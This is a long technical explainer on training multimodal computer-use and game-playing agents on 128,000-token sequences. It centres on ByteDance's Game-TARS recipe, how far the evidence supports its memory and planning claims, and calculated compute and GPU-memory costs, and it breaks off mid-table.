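# Training Multimodal Agents on 128k-Token Sequences: Effects on Memory and Planning, Costs and Limits

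## How an agent's screenshots and actions become a long training sequence

Multimodal agents are AI models that operate a computer, a phone or a video game through its screen. The model receives a screenshot and a written task, and responds with a click, a key press or typed text. Each agent contains a vision-language model, which is a large language model with an extra component that turns images into the same kind of numerical input as words. The units of that input are called tokens. A text token is a piece of a word, and an image token is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a small patch of the picture. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and screenshots fill it quickly.

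Many agents look at only the current screenshot and perhaps two or three earlier ones. A few developers instead train agents on single sequences of up to about 128,000 tokens, enough for dozens or even hundreds of screenshots along with the agent's thoughts and actions between them. ByteDance's research group Seed did this for a game-playing agent. According to *Game-TARS* (2025), such training teaches the agent to "reason and plan over much broader time horizons".

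That sentence combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A model may accept 128,000 tokens without breaking down but still fail to use a detail from 100,000 tokens back. Even if it uses the detail, it may choose its next moves no better than before.

### From a recording to a trajectory

The agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, may write a short thought, and outputs an action, which the computer carries out before returning a new screenshot. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers ByteDance's agent for desktop and phone software, defines a step as one thought, one action and the resulting observation, and a trajectory as the ordered list of steps. Many steps in the *Game-TARS* data hold just an action and a frame, because actions come only 50 to 100 milliseconds apart and a human player does not form a new thought for each one.

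Trajectories come from the model's own attempts (rollouts) or from recordings of people. The recordings need a lot of processing first. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded annotators from crowd-sourcing platforms and annotation companies working on their own computers, where one task can produce thousands of low-level events. The researchers' rules merge mouse movement into the click that ends it, add up scrolls, and join single key presses into a typed string. This produces a short list of commands such as `click(x, y, button)` or `write(text)`.

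Wang and colleagues then match each command with a screenshot. For a click, they go back to the start of the mouse's approach and take the last visibly different frame before it. A frame from the instant of the click would reveal the answer, because the pointer would already be on the correct button. Their dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps.

The training sequence for a trajectory starts with the instruction, followed by the tokens of the first screenshot, the thought and action as text, the tokens of the second screenshot, and so on to the end of the trajectory.

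### Which tokens count toward the loss

A language model trains by predicting each token from everything before it. The loss is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. Applied to a whole trajectory without exception, it would also train the model to predict the user's instruction and the computer's replies, which the agent never has to produce. Developers switch the loss off for those tokens. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), on a model that works on images by writing code, contains the standard formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

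L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | everything before yₜ)

The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens the model must write (its reasoning and its tool calls) and 0 for all others. The model still conditions on tokens with a mask of 0, such as those from screenshots, but is not penalized for failing to predict them. *REVISION* (Abaskohi, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a computer-use agent, with the loss computed only on reasoning and action text. *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (2026) computes the loss only on the action.

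Because of the mask, only a small share of the tokens in a long multimodal sequence are learning targets. If each step has a 2,769-token screenshot and 100 tokens of thought and action, about 3.5% of the sequence contributes to the loss, and the rest serves only as context.

A long trajectory can also be split into shorter training samples. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026), a trajectory of N steps becomes N samples, each with the current screenshot and the earlier actions as text, but no earlier screenshots. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes an agent that mixes screen control with typed commands. Each of its training samples keeps at most three screenshots, with 2,040 tokens for the current one and 510 for each of the two before it. A line of placeholder text replaces anything older. Samples are limited to 12,000 tokens, and only the final turn counts toward the loss.

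Samples like these never require the model to use an image from 40 steps earlier, but a single long sequence can. It also trains the model on every action it contains in one pass, with each action conditioned only on what came before it. Few of these actions are truly long-range targets, though. The first action follows one screenshot, the average action has about half the sequence before it, and only the last few have close to the full training window, the longest sequence used in training.

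### Patches, attention and position

The number of tokens in a screenshot depends on how the model divides the image. The vision component of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that several research agents build on, splits the image into squares 14 pixels on a side, computes a vector for each, and merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, about the size of a small toolbar icon.

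The model connects tokens to each other through attention. For each token, it computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector for every token up to that point. It turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to mix those tokens' content into the current token. This makes a long visual history attractive, because the token that decides a click can draw directly on a patch of the first screenshot without relying on the steps in between to pass the information along. But because the weights have a fixed total, a price shown in the third screenshot has to stand out against perhaps 100,000 other tokens.

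Attention by itself ignores how far apart two tokens are. Most current models add this information with rotary position embeddings, which split each query and key vector into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle that grows in proportion to the token's position. The attention score depends on the angle between the query and key, so for tokens at positions m and n, position affects the score only through the difference, m − n. Each pair rotates at its own speed. Fast pairs help tell neighbouring tokens apart, while slow pairs help distinguish a gap of a thousand tokens from one of fifty thousand.

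This is also one reason a developer cannot simply raise the limit on a finished model and expect good results. If training stopped at 32,000 tokens, some of the slow pairs never turned as far as they do at a distance of 128,000, so the longer input produces angles the model was not trained on. The model may still work well, but its training does not ensure it. The usual remedy is further training on longer sequences.

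An image patch has a place on the screen as well as a place in the sequence, so Qwen2.5-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. The three numbers are equal for text, and the time number stays constant within one image. In the original scheme, each axis had its own band of rotation speeds. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this hurt the understanding of long videos, so Qwen3-VL spreads all three axes over both slow and fast speeds. Wang and colleagues instead trained their Qwen-based agents with the ordinary single position number, to fit their training infrastructure.

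### How many screenshots fit in 128,000 tokens

Abaskohi and colleagues count 2,769 tokens for one screenshot in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. At that size, 128,000 tokens can hold 46 screenshots, not counting the text of instructions, thoughts and actions. Many more fit if the screenshots are smaller. The first three rows below are calculated using Qwen2.5-VL's rate of one token per 28-by-28-pixel square, rounded up to whole squares.

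| Screenshot | Tokens each | Fit in 128,000 tokens, without text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 640 × 360 pixels | 299 | 428 |
| 1280 × 720 pixels | 1,196 | 107 |
| 1920 × 1080 pixels | 2,691 | 47 |
| OSWorld, as counted by Abaskohi and colleagues | 2,769 | 46 |

A limit of 46 screenshots is adequate for ordinary desktop work. The average AgentNet demonstration has 18.6 steps and would need about 51,500 image tokens at the OSWorld rate. But 46 screenshots would cover less than half the steps for an agent with a horizon of 100 steps (the horizon is the number of steps a task needs or an agent is allowed). Text also uses part of the context. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) kept whole trajectories in context while training a desktop agent, with 64K tokens for at most 15 full-HD screenshots. At the OSWorld rate, the images would take up about two thirds of those tokens.

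*Game-TARS* limits each training sequence to 128,000 tokens and 300 images. A sequence that reaches both limits has at most about 427 tokens per image on average, and fewer once text is included, which is too few for full desktop screenshots. The images in this phase of training range from 640 × 360 to 1280 × 720 pixels. One version of the agent builds on Qwen2.5-VL. By that model's token count, 300 of the smallest images take 89,700 tokens and leave about 38,000 for text, while 300 of the largest would take 358,800. A sequence near the image limit must therefore consist almost entirely of small images, which suit games better than spreadsheets with small text.

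A sequence's token count alone doesn't indicate how much of a task it covers. If every action has its own frame and actions come 50 to 100 milliseconds apart, 300 frames span 15 to 30 seconds of play. Forty-six desktop screenshots might cover an entire office task.

The window at run time can be much smaller than the training window. The *Game-TARS* agent keeps recent frames, thoughts and actions in a sliding window with a standard length of 32,000 tokens, and retains only the text of its thoughts from older steps. The window has room for about 107 of the smallest images, or 11 desktop screenshots, so the agent never sees 300 frames at once while playing. Longer training can therefore help only by improving how the agent uses the shorter window and the retained thoughts.

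### Memory and planning are different demands

Memory here means using information that is no longer on the screen. Planning means choosing an action for its later effects. A task can require either one without the other, though developers often mention both as reasons for long context.

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone agents, includes a memory task in which the agent must collect apartment details from Apartments.com, look up company addresses in Bing, work out commuting times in Citymapper, and write the analysis in the note-taking app Joplin. By the time the agent opens the fourth app, the apartment listings are no longer on screen. *STAMP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks with the same pattern, in which a price or a verification code appears, drops out of the visual context, and is needed later. An agent can pass such a test if its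 visual history is long enough to still include the old screenshot. It doesn't need a long visual history if it wrote the information down in a thought while it could see it.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, requires planning. *PACE* (2026) explains that boxes cannot be pulled and that a box in a corner can make the puzzle permanently unsolvable. A push that looks like progress may lose the game twenty moves before the loss becomes obvious. The image always shows every wall, box and target, so a 128,000-token history would add no facts about the board. In *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent plays from the current image alone, with no record of its earlier moves.

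Some long tasks require neither memory nor planning. For example, an agent might have to archive 300 messages from an inbox, one at a time. The top message is always the next to archive, and the job is done when the inbox is empty. This may take 300 steps or more, but the current screen always shows everything the agent needs, and no step requires foresight. Success would be a good sign of reliability, but it wouldn't test the agent's memory.

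*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of distinction precisely for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent observations and actions needed to determine its choice of action. The credit assignment length is the number of future steps that must pass before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. Both lengths are short in one family of simulated-robot benchmarks the paper examines, even though each episode has 1,000 steps.

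They then built two mazes that differ in one detail. In the passive version, a sign at the start shows the agent which of two goals is correct, and the agent must walk down a long corridor and turn the right way at the end. In the active version, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to learn to make a small detour that is rewarded only at the end. Agents built on transformers, the attention-based design behind today's language models, solved the passive maze at a memory length of 1,500 steps but failed the active maze at 250.

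This is clean evidence that better memory does not necessarily bring better use of delayed consequences. How far the result carries over is less certain, because the transformers were tiny and trained from scratch, whereas a vision-language model already knows a great deal about what signs are for. Credit assignment, which means learning which past action earned a reward, is also close to planning but not identical to it.

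### Three places where long sequences can enter

Training an agent usually has three stages, and a developer can lengthen the sequences at any of them. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on large amounts of broad data, and is called long-context continued pretraining when the sequences are longer than before. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes increasing the length at this stage from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 and then to 262,144. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the outputs in a smaller set of good demonstrations, and Qwen3-VL again used longer sequences in steps, first 32K and then 256K. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts and adjusts according to how well they turn out. Lu and colleagues introduced whole trajectories at this stage. One stage can also produce data for another. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes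 adding the trained agent's best new trajectories to the fine-tuning data and returning weaker ones to continued pretraining. Long sequences are hardest to obtain in reinforcement learning, because the agent has to generate each one step by step, on running software, before learning from it.

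## What developers report: the Game-TARS recipe for training at 128k tokens

ByteDance trained Game-TARS in two stages and used sequences of up to 128,000 tokens only in the second. The first stage, continued pretraining, taught a general vision-language model to play using about 20,000 hours of recorded games, along with ordinary text and images. The second stage, which ByteDance calls post-training, used about 2,000 hours of play, plus records of agents writing code, operating desktop software or looking things up on the web. One of its stated aims was to improve long-term memory.

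| | Continued pretraining | Post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest sequence | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Most images in one sequence | 80 | 300 |
| Total tokens | 526 billion | 40 billion |
| Training steps | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Sequences per step | 2,048 | 512 |

*Game-TARS* lists 40 billion post-training tokens in its table of settings but about 20 billion in its text. Even with 40 billion, few sequences could have been close to the 128,000-token limit. At 512 sequences per step, 10,000 steps make 5.12 million sequences, which would average about 7,800 tokens each if the model saw the data once. The pretraining average, calculated the same way, is about 16,000. Putting all 40 billion tokens into full 128,000-token sequences would fill only 312,500 of them, or 6% of the total, and leave the other 94% empty, so the true share of full-length sequences must be smaller.

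Some of the longest sequences may contain no gameplay. Images make up only about a quarter of the post-training tokens, whereas 300 frames would fill 70% of a 128,000-token sequence even at the smallest frame size. A coding agent's record can reach that length without any screenshots.

The base model matters too. ByteDance built one version of Game-TARS, called Game-TARS-Dense, on Qwen2.5-VL. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, Qwen2.5-VL's long-context stage used sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and 600 billion tokens of data in total, including long agent trajectories. Game-TARS's post-training quadruples the sequence length with at most a fifteenth as much data.

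### What the agent keeps while it plays

When a step leaves the agent's 32,000-token window, its thought (if it had one) moves to a second, text-only store, and the rest is dropped. This discards more than screenshot folding, which replaces old screenshots with a short text marker but keeps the text of the actions. The second store also drops its oldest entries eventually, but ByteDance says it reaches back more than 2,000 steps. At 50 to 100 milliseconds per step, 2,000 steps cover 100 to 200 seconds of play.

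The space that thoughts take up depends on how often the agent thinks. ByteDance measured an average output of 22 tokens per step for an agent that only acts, 68 for one that thinks at every step, and 37 for the finished agent, which thinks only when needed. A thought is therefore about 46 tokens long, and the finished agent writes one roughly every third step. Over 2,000 steps, the thoughts would add up to about 30,000 tokens, nearly as much as the window. The model would then process about 62,000 tokens at once, which is one plausible reason to train beyond 32,000. However, the averages cover several very different games, and an agent that thinks less often would need much less space.

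This kind of memory works only if the thoughts contain what the agent will need later, but ByteDance refined its training thoughts by whether they helped predict the next action. The researchers first had the model predict a player's actions without thinking. Wherever it got an action wrong, they had it write a thought and try again, and they kept the thought only if the new prediction matched what the player did. A remark that there is a chest behind the mill may matter two minutes later, but it would rarely change the next key press, so the researchers would usually discard it. The original recordings are less narrowly focused on the next action, since players spoke their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute and each trajectory starts with a plan and ends with a summary.

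A text store can also preserve mistakes. In ByteDance's tests, an agent forced to think at every step sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already achieved a goal, and stopped acting. A full visual history keeps the screenshots that contradict such a thought available to the model, whereas Game-TARS keeps only the thought once those screenshots have left its window.

### Calibrating the mouse from earlier movements

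The best-explained use of history in Game-TARS is working out mouse sensitivity, which has little to do with planning. The agent moves the mouse by a relative amount, written (dx, dy). Depending on the game's sensitivity setting, the same movement may turn the view slightly in one game and spin it around in another. The agent can't tell the setting from a single screenshot, so it has to compare its earlier movements with how far the view turned.

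ByteDance's training requires the model to make this comparison. For each segment of a recording, the researchers multiply all mouse movements by one random factor, with movements capped at 180 units, and leave the frames unchanged. The same turn of the view may then correspond to a movement of 20 units in one segment and 60 in the next, so the model can predict the right number only by working out the factor from earlier steps. Trajectories have at least 80 consecutive frames to give the model enough examples. The researchers exclude the first few actions from the loss because the model could only guess them.

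A model needs some history to learn this skill, but hardly 128,000 tokens of it. Every movement gives new evidence of the same setting, so the last few seconds are as useful as the first. By Qwen2.5-VL's token count, 80 of the smallest frames take about 24,000 tokens, which fits within the first stage's limit. ByteDance also included some trajectories longer than 240 steps. If each step has its own frame, these need the longer window, because the images alone would take about 72,000 tokens. But *Game-TARS* does not compare how accurately the agent aims after training on 80 frames versus 240.

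Two other exercises train the model to use information from the start of a sequence. In some trajectories, the researchers assign "move forward" to the X key instead of W and state the change in the instructions. In others, they replace the written descriptions of the controls with short clips showing what each key does. In a longer sequence, late actions are farther from this information. But because it is always at the start, it is easier to find than an unexpected detail in a later frame.

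### The memory claim and the published comparisons

None of the experiments in *Game-TARS* tests ByteDance's claim that training at 128,000 tokens improves planning and long-term memory.

Game-TARS does report controlled comparisons of other choices. In one, an agent that thinks selectively succeeded in 63% of Minecraft attempts, compared with 55% for an agent that never thinks and 45% for one that thinks at every step. Another comparison tested a loss that gives less weight to repeated actions. A third added training data in stages. Success in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% with 200 billion tokens from other games, then to 72% with general image and text data and records of other kinds of agents. The 72% matches the agent's main result on one group of Minecraft tasks, so the extra data appears to account for 30 points of that result.

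Comparing the model before and after post-training wouldn't isolate the effect of longer sequences either. The second stage also changes the mix of games, freezes the vision component, refines the thoughts and introduces the exercises with rescaled mouse movements and reassigned keys.

The only evidence that addresses long-term memory directly is a series of screenshots in which the agent hunts foxes in Minecraft. According to the caption, the agent remembers the foxes' movements and tracks them over a long period. But the caption doesn't state how long any fox was out of sight, and a fox that ran behind a tree two seconds earlier would still be in the agent's window. ByteDance also selected the episode, so the screenshots don't show how often the agent loses track.

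### Minecraft in at most 600 steps

Game-TARS achieved strong overall results in Minecraft. ByteDance tested it on MCU, a benchmark of more than 800 tasks, and ran each task at least three times. The table shows average success rates for two versions of Game-TARS and the two strongest earlier agents in the comparison. "Embodied" tasks involve exploring and handling objects in the 3D world, and menu tasks involve crafting items through the game's 2D screens.

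| Agent | Embodied tasks | Menu tasks | Combat tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Game-TARS-Dense | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| Game-TARS-MoE-mini | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% |

The mini version is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here, 2.5 billion). It leads the Dense version by more than the Dense version leads UI-TARS-1.5. Sequence length probably doesn't explain the gap between the mini and Dense versions, because ByteDance lists the same lengths for the whole family. The two have different base models, and the Dense version's continued pretraining used only game data.

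The researchers arranged the starting situations by hand so that an agent could complete each task within 600 steps, which is 30 to 60 seconds at the pace of the training recordings. A memory that reaches back 2,000 steps doesn't discard any thoughts in that time, so these tasks can't test how the agent performs when its memory is full.

The embodied tasks put some pressure on the visual history. The mini version took an average of 188 steps on them, more than the roughly 107 small frames that fit in its window at Qwen2.5-VL's token count. In a run of average length, the earliest screenshots therefore leave the window before the end, yet the agent still does well. Its thoughts may preserve what mattered in those screenshots, or the screenshots may no longer matter, since the current view in a fight or a short search usually contains most of what a player needs. Success rates alone can't distinguish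 between these explanations, but tasks like those in STAMP could, because they require a fact after it has left the visual context.

ByteDance's other tests don't fill this gap. Two of the four web games lasted 20 seconds each, and the shooting game Doom mostly rewards fast reactions. MiniWorld, a simple 3D simulator, comes closer because ByteDance chose it partly to test memory and the agent had never trained on it. The agent did well on nearly all the maps, but there was no version trained on shorter sequences to compare it with, so the result doesn't show whether the longer sequences helped.

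### Evidence in reports on general vision-language models

Developers of general vision-language models usually test what their long-context stages achieve, but mostly by checking whether the model can find information in a long input. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such stage in detail. It used 300 billion tokens and raised the sequence length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in two steps, quadrupling it each time. In each step, 25% of the tokens came from long data, such as books, videos and documents, and the rest came from shorter material to keep the model from getting worse at ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning also increased the length, with one pass over the data at 32K tokens and another at 128K.

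Moonshot also raised the base of the rotary position embeddings, a constant that determines how slowly the slowest pairs of coordinates turn. The base went from 50,000 to 800,000, a factor of 16, and the sequences grew by the same factor. The slowest pairs therefore turn about as far over 131,072 tokens as they previously did over 8,192, and the model mostly avoids angles that did not occur in its earlier training. Faster pairs slow down by less, so the model still needs further training to adapt.

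Moonshot then ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide one piece of information in a long text or video and ask the model about it. Kimi-VL found every needle in inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. In longer inputs, up to 131,072 tokens, it found 87.0% of needles in text and 91.7% in video. This is direct evidence that the model can use distant information, at least when the question specifies what to look for. Its results on OSWorld show that retrieval alone does little for an agent. Kimi-VL completed 8.22% of the desktop tasks there, more than GPT-4o's 5.03% in the same comparison but still a small share.

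The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training on about a trillion tokens in sequences of 32,768, followed by 100 billion in sequences of 262,144. Alibaba increased the amount of agent data in the 32,768-token stage. The 262,144-token stage focused on videos and documents, and the corresponding fine-tuning stage included entire textbooks and two-hour films. The largest model without extended reasoning found a hidden video frame every time in inputs of up to 256K tokens. With an adjustment to the position embeddings, its accuracy was 99.5% at a million tokens.

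Alibaba's controlled comparisons cover the vision encoder and how its features enter the language model, but not the long-context stage. The report's desktop results allow a rough check. All the Qwen3-VL models have the same 256K window, yet their OSWorld scores range from 17.0% for the smallest model without extended reasoning to 41.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model with it. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 38.1%. Model size and reasoning clearly make a large difference even when the window length is fixed.

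In the report, Alibaba also credits the 256K window with helping Qwen3-VL match or even outperform Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on long videos. Alibaba acknowledges that the comparison may not be fair, because Qwen3-VL received up to 2,048 frames per video and Gemini 512.

Needle tests became a standard check partly because they are easy to run and score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta extended a text model from 8K to 128K tokens in six steps, moving on from each length once the model had recovered its scores on short inputs and solved the needle test perfectly. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) warned that near-perfect scores may overstate a model's ability. In the usual test, the answer comes directly after the words in the question, and language models easily learn to find a phrase and copy what follows it. An agent's task is harder because no question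 points it to the old screenshot, so it has to recognise unprompted that something it saw 40 steps ago matters now.

Training stages with long sequences are now routine. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes training at 64K, then 128K, then 256K tokens, with the largest share of the data at 128K. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) states that Alibaba raised the limit from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens and increased the proportion of long audio and video at the same time. It reports "significant improvements" in understanding long sequences, but the gain may come from the change in data as much as from the increased length.

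### The comparison that would isolate sequence length

ByteDance's Game-TARS report shows that a model can train on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens and 300 images and still become a capable game player, which was not obvious in advance. It also contains enough settings for other researchers to attempt something similar. But the finished agent's success rates, even across many benchmarks, can't establish which part of the recipe made it capable.

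ByteDance could test the effect of long sequences by starting two post-training runs from the same pretrained model. One run would use whole trajectories, and the other would use the same trajectories cut into pieces of at most 32,000 tokens, with all other settings equal. Both agents would play with the same context window and the same store of thoughts. Tasks that depend on a fact no longer in the window would measure memory, and fully visible puzzles, such as Sokoban, would measure planning. If the agent trained on whole trajectories did better only on the memory tasks, the result would support ByteDance's claim about memory but not its claim about planning.

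Only a developer with the original data can run exactly this experiment, and it has little commercial reason to pay for a second agent that it expects to be worse. The expense would be moderate by the developer's standards, because post-training used about a thirteenth as many tokens as pretraining, although each token takes more compute to process in a long sequence.

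## What calculation says about the cost of 128k-token training

Training on a 128K sequence takes about eight times as much computation as training on a 32K sequence, although the sequence is only four times as long. The extra factor of two comes from attention and can be calculated from a model's published dimensions. This section uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, as its example. Here, 32K means 32,768 tokens and 128K means 131,072.

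### Compute per token

Part of the work is the same for every token, however long the sequence. Each token's vector passes through the model's weight matrices, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, the language model has 28 layers, vectors 3,584 numbers wide, and 4 key-value heads of size 128. Heads are attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing that counts operations for the underlying text model, lists 28 query heads and 152,064 vocabulary entries. These dimensions give 7.07 billion weights that act on every token, so each token requires 14.1 billion operations.

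The rest is attention. In each layer, comparing a token's query with one earlier token's key and mixing in that token's content, called its value, takes 4 × 3,584 operations. The average token has half the sequence before it, so for a sequence of n tokens:

operations per token = 2 × weights + 2 × layers × width × n ≈ 14.1 billion + 200,704 × n

| Sequence | Fixed part per token | Attention per token | Total per token | Whole sequence |
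| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32K | 14.1 billion | 6.6 billion | 20.7 billion | 0.68 quadrillion |
| 128K | 14.1 billion | 26.3 billion | 40.4 billion | 5.3 quadrillion |

Compute per token rises by a factor of 1.95 and compute per sequence by a factor of 7.8. The table covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about three times the compute shown in the table, and the ratios stay the same.

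Attention exceeds the fixed part above about 70,000 tokens and adds little to it below 10,000. If Game-TARS's post-training sequences averaged 7,800 tokens, attention would add 11% to the fixed part for a sequence of that length.

A long training window is therefore expensive only if long trajectories fill it. Developers often pack several short documents into one sequence and mask attention so that each token attends only to its own document. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model that accepts text, images and audio. With this masking, training it at 131,072 tokens cost roughly as much as training the previous version at 65,536.

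Longer sequences increase computation per token proportionately less in larger models, because the part that doesn't depend on length grows roughly with the square of the model's width, while attention grows only in proportion to the width. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-72B gives a rise of 1.7 times per token. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that in a far larger model, Internal-2T, running on 512 processors, attention grew from 3% of processor activity at 8K tokens to 64% at a million. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention already accounts for 65% of the operations at 128K, though a share of operations is not quite the same as a share of time.

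Newer designs change this calculation more. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), only 6 of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers use full attention. The others use linear attention, whose compute per token does not grow with sequence length. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same proportion of full-attention layers, its compute per token would rise by about 31% between 32K and 128K, ignoring the small amount of compute that linear attention itself uses.

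### Memory for running and for training

While an agent runs, the model stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For each token, Qwen2.5-VL-7B stores 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 numbers of two bytes each, or 56 KiB. One OSWorld screenshot takes up about 151 MiB, and a full 128K sequence takes 7 GiB. The sequence would take 49 GiB if each of the 28 query heads had its own keys and values.

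Once the weights are loaded, an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) has room for only eight or nine 128K-token sequences, compared with about four times as many 32K-token ones. This limit matters most in reinforcement learning, where many rollouts run at once.

Training needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses, and their volume grows with the sequence. Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, found that a standard open-source setup ran out of memory above 32K tokens when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 GB GPUs. The weights and the optimizer's records take another 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB for that model regardless of sequence length, so developers have to spread them across GPUs or move part of them to the computer's main memory.

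Activation checkpointing is the usual way to reduce activation memory. The trainer keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 128K, the saved inputs still take up 24.5 GiB, so Bekman and colleagues also move them to ordinary memory.

The final layer is worse because it produces a score for every vocabulary entry at every position, which takes 74 GiB at four bytes per score. Bekman and colleagues compute the scores in chunks and discard each chunk after use. Agent training allows another solution because the loss mask excludes most tokens. If only 3.5% of the tokens count toward the loss, the trainer can compute scores for those positions alone, which takes less than 3 GiB.

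Using such measures, Bekman and colleagues trained the Llama model on 500,000-token sequences with a single GPU. A 128K sequence can therefore fit on one GPU, but training is slow. At 220 trillion operations per second, about what Xu and colleagues achieved per GPU at this length, one GPU would take 72 seconds to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single sequence.

### Splitting one sequence across GPUs

Sequence parallelism gives each GPU a slice of the same sequence. Most of a layer's operations process each token separately, so the GPUs can work without exchanging data until they reach attention, where a token in the last slice may need a key from the first.

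*DeepSpeed Ulysses* (2023) gives each GPU a slice of the sequence. Before attention, the GPUs trade data so that each one holds the whole sequence but only some of the heads. With two GPUs, each would compute 14 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 query heads over all 131,072 tokens. After attention, they trade back and continue with their slices. This works with any kind of attention, but the number of heads limits the number of GPUs. *LongVILA* (2024) points out that an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 heads can't use more than 32 GPUs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 heads also don't divide evenly among the eight GPUs of a typical server.

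Ring attention moves the keys and values instead. Each GPU keeps the queries for its own slice of the sequence, computes attention to the block of keys and values it currently holds, adds the result to a running total, and passes the block to its neighbour. Once every block has gone round the ring, every query has been compared with every key it needs. With eight GPUs, each block of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's keys and values is 32 MiB per layer.

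With ring attention, the number of heads no longer matters, but the work is uneven across GPUs because tokens in later slices have more of the sequence to attend to. "Zigzag" versions balance the work by giving each GPU one early piece and one late piece. Ring attention also requires changes to the attention code itself, which Bekman and colleagues consider its main drawback. *LongVILA* combines the two methods and supports sequences of more than two million tokens on 256 GPUs.

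Neither method reduces the total work, and both add communication. *DeepSpeed Ulysses* reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model at 131,072 tokens took 32.4 seconds per step on 64 GPUs and 9.9 seconds on 256, so four times the hardware made training 3.3 times as fast.

### Measured speeds

Xu and colleagues lengthened the sequences in four stages of 50 to 63 billion tokens each and recorded how many tokens each GPU processed per second.

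| Sequence length | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32K | 3,510 | 422 |
| 64K | 2,671 | 365 |
| 128K | 1,449 | 219 |
| 256K | 712 | 119 |

When sequences grew from 32K to 128K tokens, training slowed by a factor of 2.4 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. Both slowdowns are somewhat worse than the calculated 1.95 and 1.7 for Qwen models of similar size, even though masking between documents removed some of the attention work. The GPUs also became less efficient. By the developers' count, each GPU went from 260 trillion to 220 trillion operations per second when training the smaller model.

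These runs had no vision component to slow them down, because Xu and colleagues converted all images to tokens before training. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision component adds about 6 billion operations in the forward pass for each token of a full-HD screenshot. It encodes each screenshot separately, so the number of operations it adds per token is the same at 32K and at 128K.

*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training the model on 5 billion tokens of long documents, in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, took 2,900 GPU-hours, or about 500 tokens per second per GPU. The GPUs were H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. Two GPUs shared each sequence and four shared the model's weights and optimizer states, so one eight-GPU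 server would have been enough, but the researchers used eight servers to finish sooner.

At that speed, training a model of this size on the 40 billion tokens of Game-TARS's post-training would take about 22,000 GPU-hours. The missing comparison run would take somewhat fewer because its sequences are shorter.

Training on longer sequences can use the hardware more efficiently. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) describes a production system for training multimodal models in which GPU utilization rose from 17.0% to 38.2% of peak as the sequences got longer.

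### One long sequence or forty short ones

The comparison so far has been between long and short sequences of equal total length. Agent developers usually choose instead between one long sequence and a separate sample for each step, and the separate samples repeat much of the trajectory's content. Suppose a trajectory has 40 steps and each sample contains the current screenshot and the two before it. The first sample has one image, the second has two, and the other 38 have three, for a total of 117 images. Training on one long sequence processes each of the 40 screenshots only once.

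Attention offsets much of this apparent saving of almost two thirds. The table uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model, with 2,769 tokens per screenshot and 100 tokens of text per step, and every sample keeps the text of all earlier steps.

| | Images | Tokens | Operations to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long sequence | 40 | 114,760 | 12.8 quadrillion |
| 40 samples, full-size screenshots | 117 | 405,973 | 19.8 quadrillion |
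| 40 samples, older screenshots at half width and height | 117 | 246,044 | 11.4 quadrillion |

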